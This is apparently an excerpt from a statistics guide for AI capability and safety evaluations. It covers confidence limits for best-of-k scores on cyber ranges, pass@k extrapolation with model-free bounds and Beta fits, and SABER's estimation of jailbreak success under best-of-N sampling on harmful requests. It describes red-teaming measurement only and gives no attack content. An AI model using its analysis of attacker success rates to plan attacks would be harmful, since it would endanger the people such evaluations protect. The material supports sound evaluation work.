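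*Subsampling Extremes* (Wager, 2012) describes the tail index, which measures the shape of the tail, as quite challenging to estimate even with a few hundred to a thousand observations, because only a small fraction of them are in the tail. The estimate also depends on where the analyst decides the tail begins. In data on 2,037 stock-market flotations, Wager shows three reasonable-looking cutoffs that give substantially different results with a standard estimator. Wager's alternative measures how fast the average logarithm of the best score rises with subsample size. It is much less sensitive to the choice of cutoff, though its main advantage is stability rather than greater accuracy. It applies only to scores with heavy tails and no ceiling.

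### Overlapping halves of the same attempts

Subsamples from one set of attempts have many attempts in common, so they are not independent repetitions of the evaluation. The conversion from m to n corrects for this overlap. Evaluators who omit it and treat each subsample as a new experiment can get error bars that are far too small.

Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) made this mistake in *MHPP*, with a benchmark of 210 Python programming problems. They generated 100 solutions per problem with each model. In each of ten "rounds", they picked 50 of the 100 solutions at random and estimated pass@k from them. The reported interval was the mean of the rounds plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and n the "sample size", apparently the ten rounds. For GPT-4o, pass@5 was 64.36% ± 0.13 points. They took the narrow intervals as evidence that the benchmark gives robust results.

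But all ten rounds drew from the same 100 solutions, and any two rounds shared about half of theirs. The average over all possible halves equals the unbiased estimate from the full 100 solutions, so more rounds bring the mean closer to that estimate, not to the model's true pass@5. Without any new solutions, 1,000 rounds would have cut the margin to about 0.013 points, and adding more rounds would have shrunk it toward zero.

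When n results are independent, the averages of random halves vary about as much as the full average would vary between evaluations with n new results. (The average of a half has twice the variance of the full average, but drawing every half from the same data removes half of that variance.) The standard deviation across rounds is therefore a reasonable standard error for pass@5 on these 210 problems, and dividing it by √10 was the error. Without that division, the margin for GPT-4o is about 0.4 points.

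Even that margin excludes the uncertainty from the choice of the 210 problems. If they are meant to represent a wider range of programming tasks, the margin could be as large as 6.5 points, 50 times the published one.

### When to use these methods for pass@k

For pass@k on a single task, exact intervals are nearly always better. Suppose 1 of 100 independent attempts succeeds, so the unbiased estimate of pass@10 is 10%. A subsample of m = 20 attempts includes the success 20% of the time, which gives an estimate of 50%, and otherwise the estimate is zero. Using the √n rate for an average, the corrected subsampling interval is −22% to 18%, while the transformed Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.3% to 43%. With no successes, the subsampling interval is 0% to 0%, like the ordinary bootstrap's.

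Subsampling also needs many more attempts than exact intervals do. The unbiased estimate requires a subsample size m of at least k, and n must be many times larger than m. Evaluators with that many attempts, and more than a handful of successes and failures, can usually rely on the ordinary bootstrap or the delta method.

One exception is a long series of attempts that are not independent, for example because a shared system changes slowly while the tests run, so the binomial distribution no longer applies. Politis and Romano's method extends to series whose overall behavior is stable over time. It uses blocks of consecutive attempts as the subsamples, because random draws would break up the dependence. Doukhan and colleagues give an example in which each value is half the previous one plus either 0 or ½, chosen at random. The average gap between the maximum and the ceiling is twice as large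 as for independent values with the same uniform distribution, so evaluators who treated the values as independent would set the limit too low.

For graded results, these methods are worth considering when evaluators have hundreds of attempts, finely graded scores and a good reason to expect a particular tail shape. The median best-of-k score is easier to estimate than a ceiling. If k stays fixed while n grows, it is an ordinary quantile, and Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025) prove in *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* that the m-out-of-n bootstrap works for such quantiles under mild conditions. However, their bound on its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, so a small m weakens the guarantee here too.

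## Confidence bands for a best score at any sample size

Subsampling gave almost no information about GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest possible time on Zero Energy, because the limit depended on an unknown tail shape. If evaluators instead ask about the best of a stated number k of new attempts, they can get limits that are valid for any number of attempts and any distribution of scores. These limits are sometimes too wide to be useful, but evaluators can work out beforehand when that will happen.

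### From one attempt to the best of k

Let F(x) again be the probability that one attempt scores x or less. A 95% confidence band for F is a pair of curves, L below and U above, calculated from the n observed scores. In at least 95% of evaluations, the two curves enclose F at every x at once. The best of k independent attempts scores x or less with probability F(x)^k, so whenever the band holds,

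L(x)^k ≤ F(x)^k ≤ U(x)^k.

Lourie and colleagues use this to turn one band for F into limits on the best score for every k at once, with no further loss of confidence. The median best-of-k score is the smallest score x at which F(x) reaches 0.5^(1/k). Its upper limit is the score at which the lower curve L reaches that level, and its lower limit is the score at which the upper curve U does.

The method was developed for choosing training settings (hyperparameter search), but it requires only that the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, so it also applies to repeated runs of a model under a fixed setup. It still works if evaluators draw a prompt at random from a fixed list for every attempt, but not if they improve the prompt after seeing earlier results.

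### Three kinds of band

The simplest band comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Take the share of observed scores at or below x, and add and subtract

ε = √(ln(2/α) / (2n)),

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 100 attempts, ε is 0.136. For the best of four, F has to reach 0.5^(1/4), or 0.841. The lower curve gets there when the observed share reaches 0.977, which happens at the third-highest score. The upper curve gets there when the observed share reaches 0.705, at the 30th-highest. The median best-of-four score is therefore between those two scores. For the best of five, the observed share would have to reach 1.007, which is impossible, so there is no upper limit except the top of the scale.

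The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) band also has the same width at every score, but its width comes from the exact distribution of the largest gap between F and the observed shares. This makes it slightly narrower, at 0.134 instead of 0.136 for 100 attempts.

Best-of-k scores depend on the shares close to 100%, where a constant-width band is wider than it needs to be because these shares are much easier to estimate precisely than shares close to 50%. The third band, from *A Probabilistic Upper Bound on Differential Entropy* (Learned-Miller and DeStefano, 2008), narrows at the extremes. If there are no ties, the value of F at the i-th lowest score follows a Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution, whatever F is, which gives an interval for F at each observed score. The method widens all n intervals to the same individual confidence level, chosen so that all of them hold at once 95% of the time. Because F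 never decreases, limits at the observed scores also give limits between them.

The table shows the largest k for which each 95% band gives an upper limit on the median best-of-k score. The last column uses intervals with equal error at both ends. *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands* (Weine, McPeek and Abney, 2021) gives the approximation used for their individual confidence level.

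| Attempts (n) | DKW | KS | Order-statistic band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 3 | about 5 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | about 10 |
| 500 | 11 | 11 | about 47 |

The largest k grows only with the square root of n for the constant-width bands, but almost in proportion to n for the order-statistic band.

Lourie and colleagues improve the bands slightly by using the narrowest interval from each Beta distribution instead of the equal-tailed one. For the highest score, the Beta distribution peaks at 1, so the narrowest interval puts all of its error at the lower end, which determines the upper limit on the best score. Their software, opda, uses these intervals by default and also offers the other bands. Evaluators who need only an upper limit, to support a claim that a model can't do something, could get by with even fewer attempts by using a one-sided band. Weine and colleagues describe how to calculate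 one.

### Why the median is easier to bound than the mean

The mean best-of-k score is easy to estimate by averaging the best score from every group of k different attempts. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) gives a direct formula for this average, in which the i-th lowest of n scores has weight C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k).

Bounding the mean is much harder, because it depends on how high the unseen scores could be. Suppose none of 100 attempts gets past step 20 of a 32-step cyber range. The 95% order-statistic band still allows for about 6.5% of attempts getting further, which would give the best of five a 29% chance of doing so. An upper limit on the mean must allow for all of those better attempts completing the range, and this alone adds 3.4 steps. If the scale had no maximum score, the upper limit would be infinite. The upper limit on the median best-of-five score is no higher than step 20, because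 the chance of a higher score is below 50%.

One drawback of the median for safety is that an attacker has up to a 50% chance of exceeding it. Evaluators can bound a higher percentile of the best-of-k score in the same way, for example by replacing 0.5 with 0.9, but they need many more attempts.

### Coverage and sample size

To test the order-statistic bands, Lourie and colleagues simulated scores much as in their bootstrap test, but based them on 1,024 training runs for each of two language models, DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3. In each of 1,024 simulated repetitions, they drew 48 scores, calculated the band and checked whether it contained the whole median curve. The bands' actual coverage matched the stated level across the confidence levels they tried. This test is stricter than the one the bootstrap failed, which checked coverage at one k at a time.

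The result was expected, because they also prove that for scores without ties, the median curve stays within its limits exactly when F stays within its band. The simulation is therefore mainly a check on the software. It used smooth distributions, so it doesn't show what happens when scores move in whole steps.

They also measured how many runs the bands need. The largest k with a useful upper limit grew almost linearly with the number of runs. At 80% confidence, bounding the first k attempts took about 6.25 times k runs, or 63 for the best of ten. The measurements used DeBERTaV3's scores, but the point at which the upper limit disappears depends only on the number of runs and the confidence level, so the rule applies to other scores without ties. At 95% confidence, the equal-tailed band needs roughly 10 times k runs.

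An 80% confidence level is low for a safety claim, and even less adequate for comparing two models. Lourie and colleagues tentatively suggest that there is strong evidence one model is better if the two bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve. But two independent 80% bands both contain their true curves only 64% of the time.

### A simpler limit for one k

Evaluators who choose a single k in advance don't need a band. If there are no ties, one attempt scores below the median best-of-k score with probability 0.5^(1/k), and all n attempts do so with probability 0.5^(n/k). The best observed score is therefore above the median best-of-k score with probability

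1 − 0.5^(n/k).

Setting this confidence to 95% gives n = k × ln(0.05)/ln(0.5), or about 4.3k, which is 44 attempts for the best of ten. When n equals k, the confidence is only 50%, so the best score from ten observed runs has only an even chance of being an upper limit on the median best of the next ten.

Lower completion times are better, so the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve times, 5 hours 18 minutes, gives a lower limit. With 98% confidence, the median time for the faster of two new runs is at least that long. The same limit holds for the median of the fastest of three new runs with 94% confidence.

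With more attempts, evaluators can use a lower-ranked score and get a tighter limit. For the best of ten, 69 attempts are enough to use the second-highest score, and 100 are enough to use the third-highest. Engineers call this Wilks' formula. *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks’ method*, from the documentation for the statistics package OpenTURNS, gives the standard example, in which the highest of 59 simulations is above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, the method has become popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and fits well into existing regulation.

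The same reasoning gives lower limits on a best score. The third-highest of ten scores can exceed the median best-of-ten score only if at least three attempts exceed it. Each attempt has at most a 6.7% chance of doing so, so this happens in at most 2.5% of evaluations. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in each of its three best attempts, so with 97% confidence its median best-of-ten score is 32. Ten attempts are therefore enough for a strong claim about what the model can do, but far too few for an upper limit on a best-of-ten score.

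Running 44 attempts is affordable on ranges like The Last Ones. A run of 100 million tokens on that range cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI ran each model ten times, which is enough for a 95% upper limit only on the best of two attempts. Running GLM-5.2 44 times would cost about $2,000. A 95% upper limit on the 90th percentile of its best-of-ten score would take 285 attempts, or about $13,000.

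The 95% guarantee applies to one k chosen before anyone sees the results. Evaluators who calculate limits for many values of k and report the most convenient one should instead use a band, which covers every k at once. At 95% confidence, a two-sided limit for a single k needs about 5.3 × k attempts, and a band needs roughly twice as many.

### Scores with ties

Cyber-range scores count whole steps, so many attempts tie. The limit for a single k is still valid, because ties can only raise the probability that the best observed score is at least the median best-of-k score.

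When scores are tied, the bands' coverage is no longer exact. According to Dümbgen and Wellner (2014), in *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, the KS band contains F with at least the stated probability for any distribution, and with exactly that probability if F is continuous. Lourie and colleagues recommend the KS band for tied scores and leave open whether the order-statistic band is also conservative.

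A short argument suggests that the band is still valid for step counts. A step count can be treated as a rounded continuous score that also measures progress within each step. At each whole step, F and the number of attempts at or below that step are the same for both scores. If the band's limits at a score depend only on that number, the band for the step counts can fail only where the band for the continuous score also fails. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) proves this for Dümbgen and Wellner's band, which also narrows at the extremes. The argument also covers the order-statistic band, provided that the software sets the limits at a tied score using the number of attempts at or below it.

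A conservative band can be much wider than necessary when there are few distinct scores. The extreme case is a pass/fail task, which has only two. After 100 failures, the 95% order-statistic band allows a success rate of up to about 6.5%, because it is built to cover a hundred different scores. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval stops at 3.6%.

### When there is no useful upper limit

If k is too close to n, the only upper limit is the top of the scale. No better band could avoid this without further assumptions. Suppose that a model has a rare way of completing the whole range, just common enough to make a complete solve the median best-of-k result. All n attempts would still miss it with probability 0.5^(n/k), and the results would then look exactly like those of a model that could never complete the range. A valid 95% method can be wrong at most 5% of the time, so for the weaker model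 it can give a limit below the top with probability at most

0.05 × 2^(n/k).

That is 10% when n equals k and 20% when n is twice k. It reaches 100% only when n is about 4.3k. The single-k limit needs that many attempts, so it can't be improved on in this respect. Dümbgen and Wellner give a general form of this result, adapted from a 1956 argument by Bahadur and Savage.

The only way around the requirement is to assume something about the unseen scores. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) does this for hyperparameter search. With 48 runs at 80% confidence, the assumption-free band had no useful upper limit beyond the best of eight, while a band based on a model of the tail extended beyond the best of 48. The model assumes that performance falls off smoothly around the best settings, with normally distributed noise, and it closely matched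 1,024 training runs in each of three scenarios. Rare breakthroughs on a cyber range may not follow a smooth pattern, so evaluators would need separate evidence before using the model there.

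## Predicting success at more attempts than were run

Attackers can often make far more attempts than evaluators can. A test might include ten attempts per task when the worry is someone who makes a thousand. For a single task, the only loss is precision, because the transformed Clopper-Pearson interval remains valid when k is larger than n. For an average over tasks, the same results can fit very different values of pass@k. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of many tasks and succeeds on 10% of them. If the tasks are all equally hard, pass@10 is 65%. If the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@10 is 10%. One attempt per task can't distinguish these cases, however many tasks there are.

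### What the results show without a model

A second attempt at each task would distinguish those two cases, but not all others. Singh and Singh prove that some cases remain indistinguishable for every number of attempts n. The chance of c successes in n attempts at a task is C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c), which contains no power of p higher than pⁿ. The success counts therefore depend on the spread of p across tasks only through the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ, called the first n moments. Average pass@k depends on the first k moments, so the counts determine it when k is at most n, but usually not when k is larger. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise but doesn't reveal any higher moments.

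For example, suppose a model makes three attempts at each task. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, equal shares of the tasks will have zero, one, two and three successes. The shares are exactly the same if half the tasks have a success probability of 21.1% and the other half 78.9%. But the average chance of failing 100 attempts in a row is 1 in 101 in the first case and about 1 in 40 billion in the second.

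Statisticians knew about this limit long before language models existed. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that the limit has often led statisticians to treat such distributions as unidentifiable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) studies many coins with different biases, each tossed t times. When t is small, every method of recovering the distribution of biases has a worst-case error of order 1/t, even with unlimited coins.

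The results do still limit pass@k. Let q be the average chance that a task goes unsolved in n attempts. For k above n, Singh and Singh show that

1 − q ≤ average pass@k ≤ 1 − q^(k/n).

The lower bound holds because extra attempts can't reduce the chance of at least one success. The upper bound holds because a task's chance of failing all k attempts is its chance of failing all n attempts raised to the power k/n, and this function is convex, so its average over tasks is at least q^(k/n).

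If half the tasks go unsolved in ten attempts, pass@100 is between 50% and 99.9%. The low end holds if the unsolved tasks are impossible and the model always solves the others, and the high end holds if p is 6.7% for every task. Sampling error widens the range. If 50 of 100 randomly drawn tasks went unsolved, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for q is 39.8% to 60.2%. Substituting the ends of that interval into the two bounds gives a valid interval for pass@100 of 39.8% to 99.99%.

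If the model solves no tasks, the exact upper limit for a fixed set of tasks still applies when k is larger than n. With 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, the upper limit for pass@100 is 26%.

These bounds use only the share of unsolved tasks. The number of successes on each task provides more information. For example, if a model solves half of 100 tasks on ten out of ten attempts, the tasks are clearly not equally hard. Singh and Singh calculated the exact range of pass@1000 compatible with these counts. They used public data with 10,000 attempts per task and assumed an unlimited number of tasks with the same mix of difficulty.

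| Model and benchmark | pass@1000 in the data | Range from 16 attempts per task | Range from 64 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5% to 99.997% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

The ranges for 64 attempts are surprisingly narrow, given that 1,000 is almost 16 times as many. A theorem about approximating powers by polynomials helps explain this, because it implies that the range is never wider than 4e^(−n²/k). The counts therefore nearly determine pass@k when k is well below n². The mix of tasks also matters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one task with a p of 0.13% accounted for nearly all the remaining failures, and every other task had a p above 20%.

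Real benchmarks have a limited number of tasks. With 16 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, the simple interval based on q would typically run from 58% to nearly 100% for the 8B model. A method that used all the counts could do better, but Singh and Singh leave its finite-sample version to future work.

Small extrapolations are easier. Ecologists have a similar problem when they predict how many new species further trapping would find. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes an estimator that Good and Toulmin published in 1956. If each task is a species and each success is a sighting, the number of additional tasks solved by doubling the attempts is approximately the number solved exactly once, minus the number solved exactly twice, plus the number solved exactly three times, and so on.

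Suppose half the tasks are impossible and the other half have a 0.2 probability of success on each attempt. After ten attempts per task, this formula predicts a pass@20 of 49.7% on average, and the true value is 49.4%. But with 100 tasks, the prediction's standard error is about 9 percentage points. The formula is also reliable only when success is fairly rare on each task. A task solved in all ten attempts would wrongly subtract one from the total.

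*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that, when extrapolating to at most twice the original number of observations, the estimator's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best possible. Larger extrapolations quickly become unreliable. According to *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019), the error approaches zero as the sample grows only if the ratio of new to old observations grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of old ones. Predicting success at a thousand attempts from ten therefore usually requires an assumption about how p varies between tasks.

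### Power laws

The simplest assumption is that the curve keeps its shape. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which produced the 10,000-attempt data, found that pass@k on many benchmarks was close to

exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the results. The negative logarithm of pass@k then falls as a power of k. The paper warns that the fit is less exact than the scaling laws for training, most obviously on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proofs.

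GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on SRE-Bench was 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. A power law through those two points predicts 87% within 100 attempts and 94% within 1,000. Without assuming a statistical model, the bounds for 100 attempts are 68.7% and practically 100%.

The power-law fit is surprising because the failure rate on any one task falls exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the power law to the hardest tasks. As k grows, the model solves the easier tasks, and the remaining failures come from tasks with ever smaller p. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), for some positive b, the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b). For instance, if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). They also prove the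 converse under mild conditions, that a power law in the average failure rate implies a density of this form near p = 0.

This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with attack success rising faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every harmful request had succeeded within the attempts made, so there were no very hard requests to slow the curve. Predicting a power law therefore means assuming something about the tasks that the model rarely solves, and a short test provides little evidence about those.

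Kazdan and colleagues find four faults in the usual way of fitting power laws, which is to estimate pass@k for every k up to n and draw a straight line through the estimates on logarithmic scales:

- The points are not independent. On a task with some successes and some failures, the estimate for one k determines the estimates for all the others.
- Their errors differ greatly in size, but the regression gives them equal weight. For a task with a p of 5% and 20 attempts, the standard error is 5 percentage points for pass@1 and 48 for pass@20.
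- Some datasets don't follow a power law.
- Even where one does hold, it may hold only for large k. If the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2, a line through k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a failure rate of 0.4% at k = 1,000, but the true rate is 2.6%.

In their tests, the regression often predicted pass rates above 100%, but the version they describe makes pass@k itself proportional to a power of k. The formula in *Large Language Monkeys* can't exceed 100%, so it avoids this problem, although it still has the four faults.

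### Fitting a Beta distribution

Kazdan and colleagues model the tasks instead of the curve. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, as *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had done earlier. The chance of s successes in n attempts at a task is then

C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta distribution's total probability 1. They multiply these chances over all tasks and choose the α and β that make the product largest. Average pass@k follows from the same formula that hierarchical models use, except that k can now be larger than n.

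This avoids the first two faults, because each task's count is used once, with the right weight. It also improves on Schaeffer and colleagues' method of fitting a distribution, which sorted the tasks' observed success rates into bins. In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, binning put too much weight on very hard tasks and so made pass@k estimates too low for large k.

To test the method, Kazdan and colleagues used existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, covering programming, mathematics and harmful requests. They predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from subsets of at most about 1% of the attempts. Their predictions were the closest to the truth for nearly every model, k and budget. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the older methods.

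The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Beta fit, because the new method also spent more attempts on hard tasks and its rivals did not. A simulation with 64 tasks and 256 attempts in total measured the two effects separately. With attempts spread evenly, the typical error in pass@1000 was 0.4 percentage points for the new fit and 17 for the binned one. Concentrating attempts on hard tasks lowered these errors to 0.2 and 5 points. The fit therefore mattered much more than the allocation, but the simulation drew success probabilities uniformly from 0 to 1, which is a Beta distribution, so the fit's assumption held exactly.

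Singh and Singh tested the Beta fit on real data, using the counts expected from 64 attempts per task. It predicted a pass@1000 of 91.3% for Llama 3 8B on MATH, where the best estimate from all 10,000 attempts was 93.4%. On CodeContests it predicted 27.7%, where the best estimate was 31.9%. The 31.9% is higher than the 28.7% in the table because it uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives unsolved tasks some chance of success. The predictions were therefore about 2 and 4 points too low. Errors of that size may be acceptable, but underestimates are the wrong kind of error for a claim that a model can't do something. On MATH, the error is also larger than the uncertainty that the Beta assumption was supposed to remove, since the counts alone left a range of only 0.2 points.

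On GSM8K, the Beta fit instead overestimated success. It predicted a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 after 1,000 attempts, but the rate in the data was about 1 in 480. The fit could not represent one very hard task among many easy ones.

Researchers already use such fits with much less data. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and notes that two fitted numbers determine the whole pass@k curve without further runs, which is true only if the Beta assumption holds. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) compares its Beta-based predictions with observed results at k = 5 and k = 10. It fitted the model to ten samples per question, so the comparison is a useful check of the fit but doesn't test extrapolation.

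### Spending more attempts on hard tasks

For large k, pass@k depends mostly on the tasks the model rarely solves, so more attempts at a task it solves half the time are mostly wasted. Kazdan and colleagues' rule is to make each new attempt at the task with the fewest successes so far. Ties go to the task with the fewest attempts, and any remaining ties are broken at random.

They support the rule by working out the ideal allocation for a simple estimator of pass@k, if evaluators somehow knew every p. The number of attempts at a task should be proportional to

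√(p × (1 − p)^(2k−1)).

For k = 100, this is largest at p = 0.5%, and a task with that p should get about 30 times as many attempts as one with p = 5%. An impossible task should get none. The practical rule doesn't distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one, so it keeps assigning attempts to both.

This is useful when the question is whether tasks are impossible. In one simulation, half of 100 tasks had a p of 0.3 and half were impossible. The Beta fit overestimated pass@1000 and improved slowly with budget when attempts were spread evenly, but it quickly approached the correct 50% under the adaptive rule. Each solvable task soon had a success, so nearly all the remaining budget went to the impossible ones. Hundreds of straight failures on a task are good evidence that it is at least very hard. The rule helps little when most tasks are hard, because it then saves few attempts.

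Adaptive allocation makes the number of attempts at a task depend on its results, which invalidates the simpler methods (the unbiased pass@k estimate and the Clopper-Pearson interval). For example, if p is 30% and evaluators stop working on a task after its first success, the observed success rate will average 52%, because an early success ends the test before failures can lower the rate. The Beta likelihood remains correct because the choice of the next task depends only on results already in the data.

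Evaluators can first run the same number of attempts at every task and use those for direct estimates and model-free bounds. They can then add adaptive attempts and use them only to fit the curve. Singh and Singh caution that trying hard tasks more often does not by itself determine pass@k for large k, so the fit still depends on the curve's assumed shape.

### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same Beta likelihood for attack success rates. Their method, SABER, relies on a simple approximation for large k:

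attack success rate at k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that resist all k attempts thus falls as a power of k. If α is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut that share in half. A smaller α means slower growth in risk, although one passage in the paper states the reverse.

The version that worked best in most of their tests, SABER-Anchored, starts from the success rate already measured at n attempts:

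predicted rate at k = 1 − (1 − measured rate at n) × (n/k)^α.

This removes β from the formula. It also corrects part of the error if the Beta distribution fits poorly, because the curve has to pass through the observed result.

Feng and colleagues tested it on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two graders. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, then used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, which is the figure in the abstract and the average of the 12 errors listed in the results. The paper's introduction gives 1.25.

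The baseline's average error was 12.04 points, but it was a weak comparison because it used the plug-in shortcut, which treats every request with no success in 100 attempts as impossible. SABER's own accuracy is more informative. Its predictions were within about 3 points of the true rate in 11 of the 12 combinations, too low in nine of them and too high in two. In the worst case it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to underestimate risk.

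They also rearrange the formula to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three examples, they used 200 attempts per request to predict when the rate would reach 95%. The predictions were 466, 381 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, and the last prediction falls within the 200 attempts already run. Longer extrapolations can be very unstable. For example, if 67% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.28, reaching 95% would take about 84,000 attempts. It would take about 26,000 if α were 0.34, and about 530,000 if α were 0.22.

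Their advice on how to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests conflicts with the model-free results. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, they estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. This makes sense if the Beta assumption is true, because every request then helps to estimate the same two parameters. Without that assumption, ten attempts per request can't determine the moments needed for pass@1000, however many requests there are. The choice made little difference in their real data. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was 2.27 points for 200 attempts at each of 40 requests and 2.15 points for 50 attempts at each of 159.

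For a 95% interval, Feng and colleagues replace α in the anchored formula with α plus and minus 1.96 standard errors. This leaves out the sampling error in the measured rate at n. It also leaves out any error in the Beta assumption, which seems to matter more. In the worst case above, the standard error of α is roughly 0.035, so the interval would run from about 80% to 85%, well below the true rate of 88.6%.

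Their own goodness-of-fit tests give some warning of this. The Beta distribution passed in nine combinations, failed in two and was marginal in one, which had the worst prediction. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a clearer warning when it fitted a related model to 100 attempts per request. At 100 attempts, the fitted curve gave success rates of 55%, 19% and 9% for three models, but the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%, so the paper drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. It used a cruder fitting method than SABER and did not anchor the curve, so this is not a direct test of SABER.

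### When some tasks are impossible

A Beta distribution gives no task a p of exactly zero, so its pass@k curve approaches 100% as k grows. In the earlier example, where half the tasks are impossible and half have a p of 0.2, true pass@k levels off at 50%. With ten attempts per task and many tasks, the maximum-likelihood fit has an α of about 0.59 and a β of about 5.4.

| Attempts (k) | True pass@k | Fitted Beta curve |
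|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.6% | 46.9% |
| 20 | 49.4% | 60.6% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 83.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 95.5% |

At ten attempts, the fitted curve is only 2 points too high, an error too small to notice in a test with 100 tasks. The misfit is clearer in the number of successes per task, where the fitted model predicts that 22% of tasks will have exactly one success, but only 13% do. Even so, a standard goodness-of-fit test would detect the problem in only about 60% of evaluations with 100 tasks.

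An interval calculated from the fit doesn't account for the error from assuming the wrong distribution. With 100 tasks, a typical 95% interval for pass@100 would be about 65% to 92%. With 1,000 tasks it would narrow to about 79% to 87%, still far above 50%. The standard error measures how much α and β would change if the evaluation were repeated with new data, assuming that some Beta distribution is correct. More tasks bring the estimates closer to the best-fitting Beta distribution, but even that distribution is wrong. Bootstrapping the tasks and refitting each time has the same limitation, since every refit assumes a Beta distribution.

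Adding a share of impossible tasks, π, is an easy improvement. Feng and colleagues describe this extension, and Kazdan and colleagues tried a similar one. Average pass@k becomes

(1 − π) × (pass@k from the Beta distribution),

and evaluators fit π together with α and β. In this example, the extended model fits the counts almost perfectly and correctly levels off at 50%.

But a statistical model that includes impossible tasks can underestimate success at more attempts. If the "impossible" half actually had a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, true pass@1000 would be 82%, but the fitted curve would usually still level off near 50%. After ten attempts per task, the share of tasks with at least one success would be 45.1% instead of 44.6%, and detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of tasks. A good fit to ten attempts therefore doesn't rule out this error, which is the more dangerous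 one when the claim is that an AI model can't do something.

### Reporting a prediction

Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators keep direct estimates, model-free ranges and model-based forecasts separate. In practice, a prediction for k attempts from n attempts per task could follow these steps:

1. Report pass@n, the largest number of attempts that the data cover directly, with its interval.
2. Calculate the model-free bounds for pass@k, using a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of unsolved tasks.
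3. Fit the Beta distribution with and without a share of impossible tasks, and report both curves. Describe each interval as conditional on its model.
4. Test both models on held-out attempts. Fit them to a small part of the data and predict a result that the rest can check.

The held-out test should extrapolate by a similar factor to the real prediction. To predict success at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per task, evaluators would fit the models to ten of those attempts, predict pass@100 and compare the prediction with the direct estimate. For the task set in which half the tasks are impossible, the plain Beta curve would predict 83% and the direct estimate would be about 50%, so the error would be obvious. Evaluators with only ten attempts per task can't usefully test a tenfold extrapolation, because they would have to fit the models to one attempt per task, which is only enough to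 estimate the average p.

Passing the test supports the model up to n attempts. It gives much less assurance about tasks with p between roughly 1/k and 1/n. These mostly go unsolved in the test, but someone with k attempts would often solve them. Singh and Singh treat this band of p values as a warning sign rather than a measure of the uncertainty. In artificial task sets with the same share of failures in the band, the width of the model-free range still varied enormously.

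Here is what the report might contain for 100 of the half-impossible tasks, with ten attempts at each and 55 tasks unsolved.

| Basis for the estimate of pass@100 | Result |
|---|---|
| Model-free bounds, 95% confidence | 35% to 99.97% |
| Beta distribution | 83% (65% to 92% if the model is right) |
| Beta distribution with impossible tasks | 50% |

The two fitted curves differ by 33 points but fit the data almost equally well. The lower bound of 35% requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it can support a claim that the model solves many of these tasks. None of the three rows supports a claim that the model solves no more than half. To support that claim, evaluators would need more attempts at the 55 unsolved tasks, and the adaptive rule would put most of the budget there.

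## Estimating rare successes from partial progress and output probabilities

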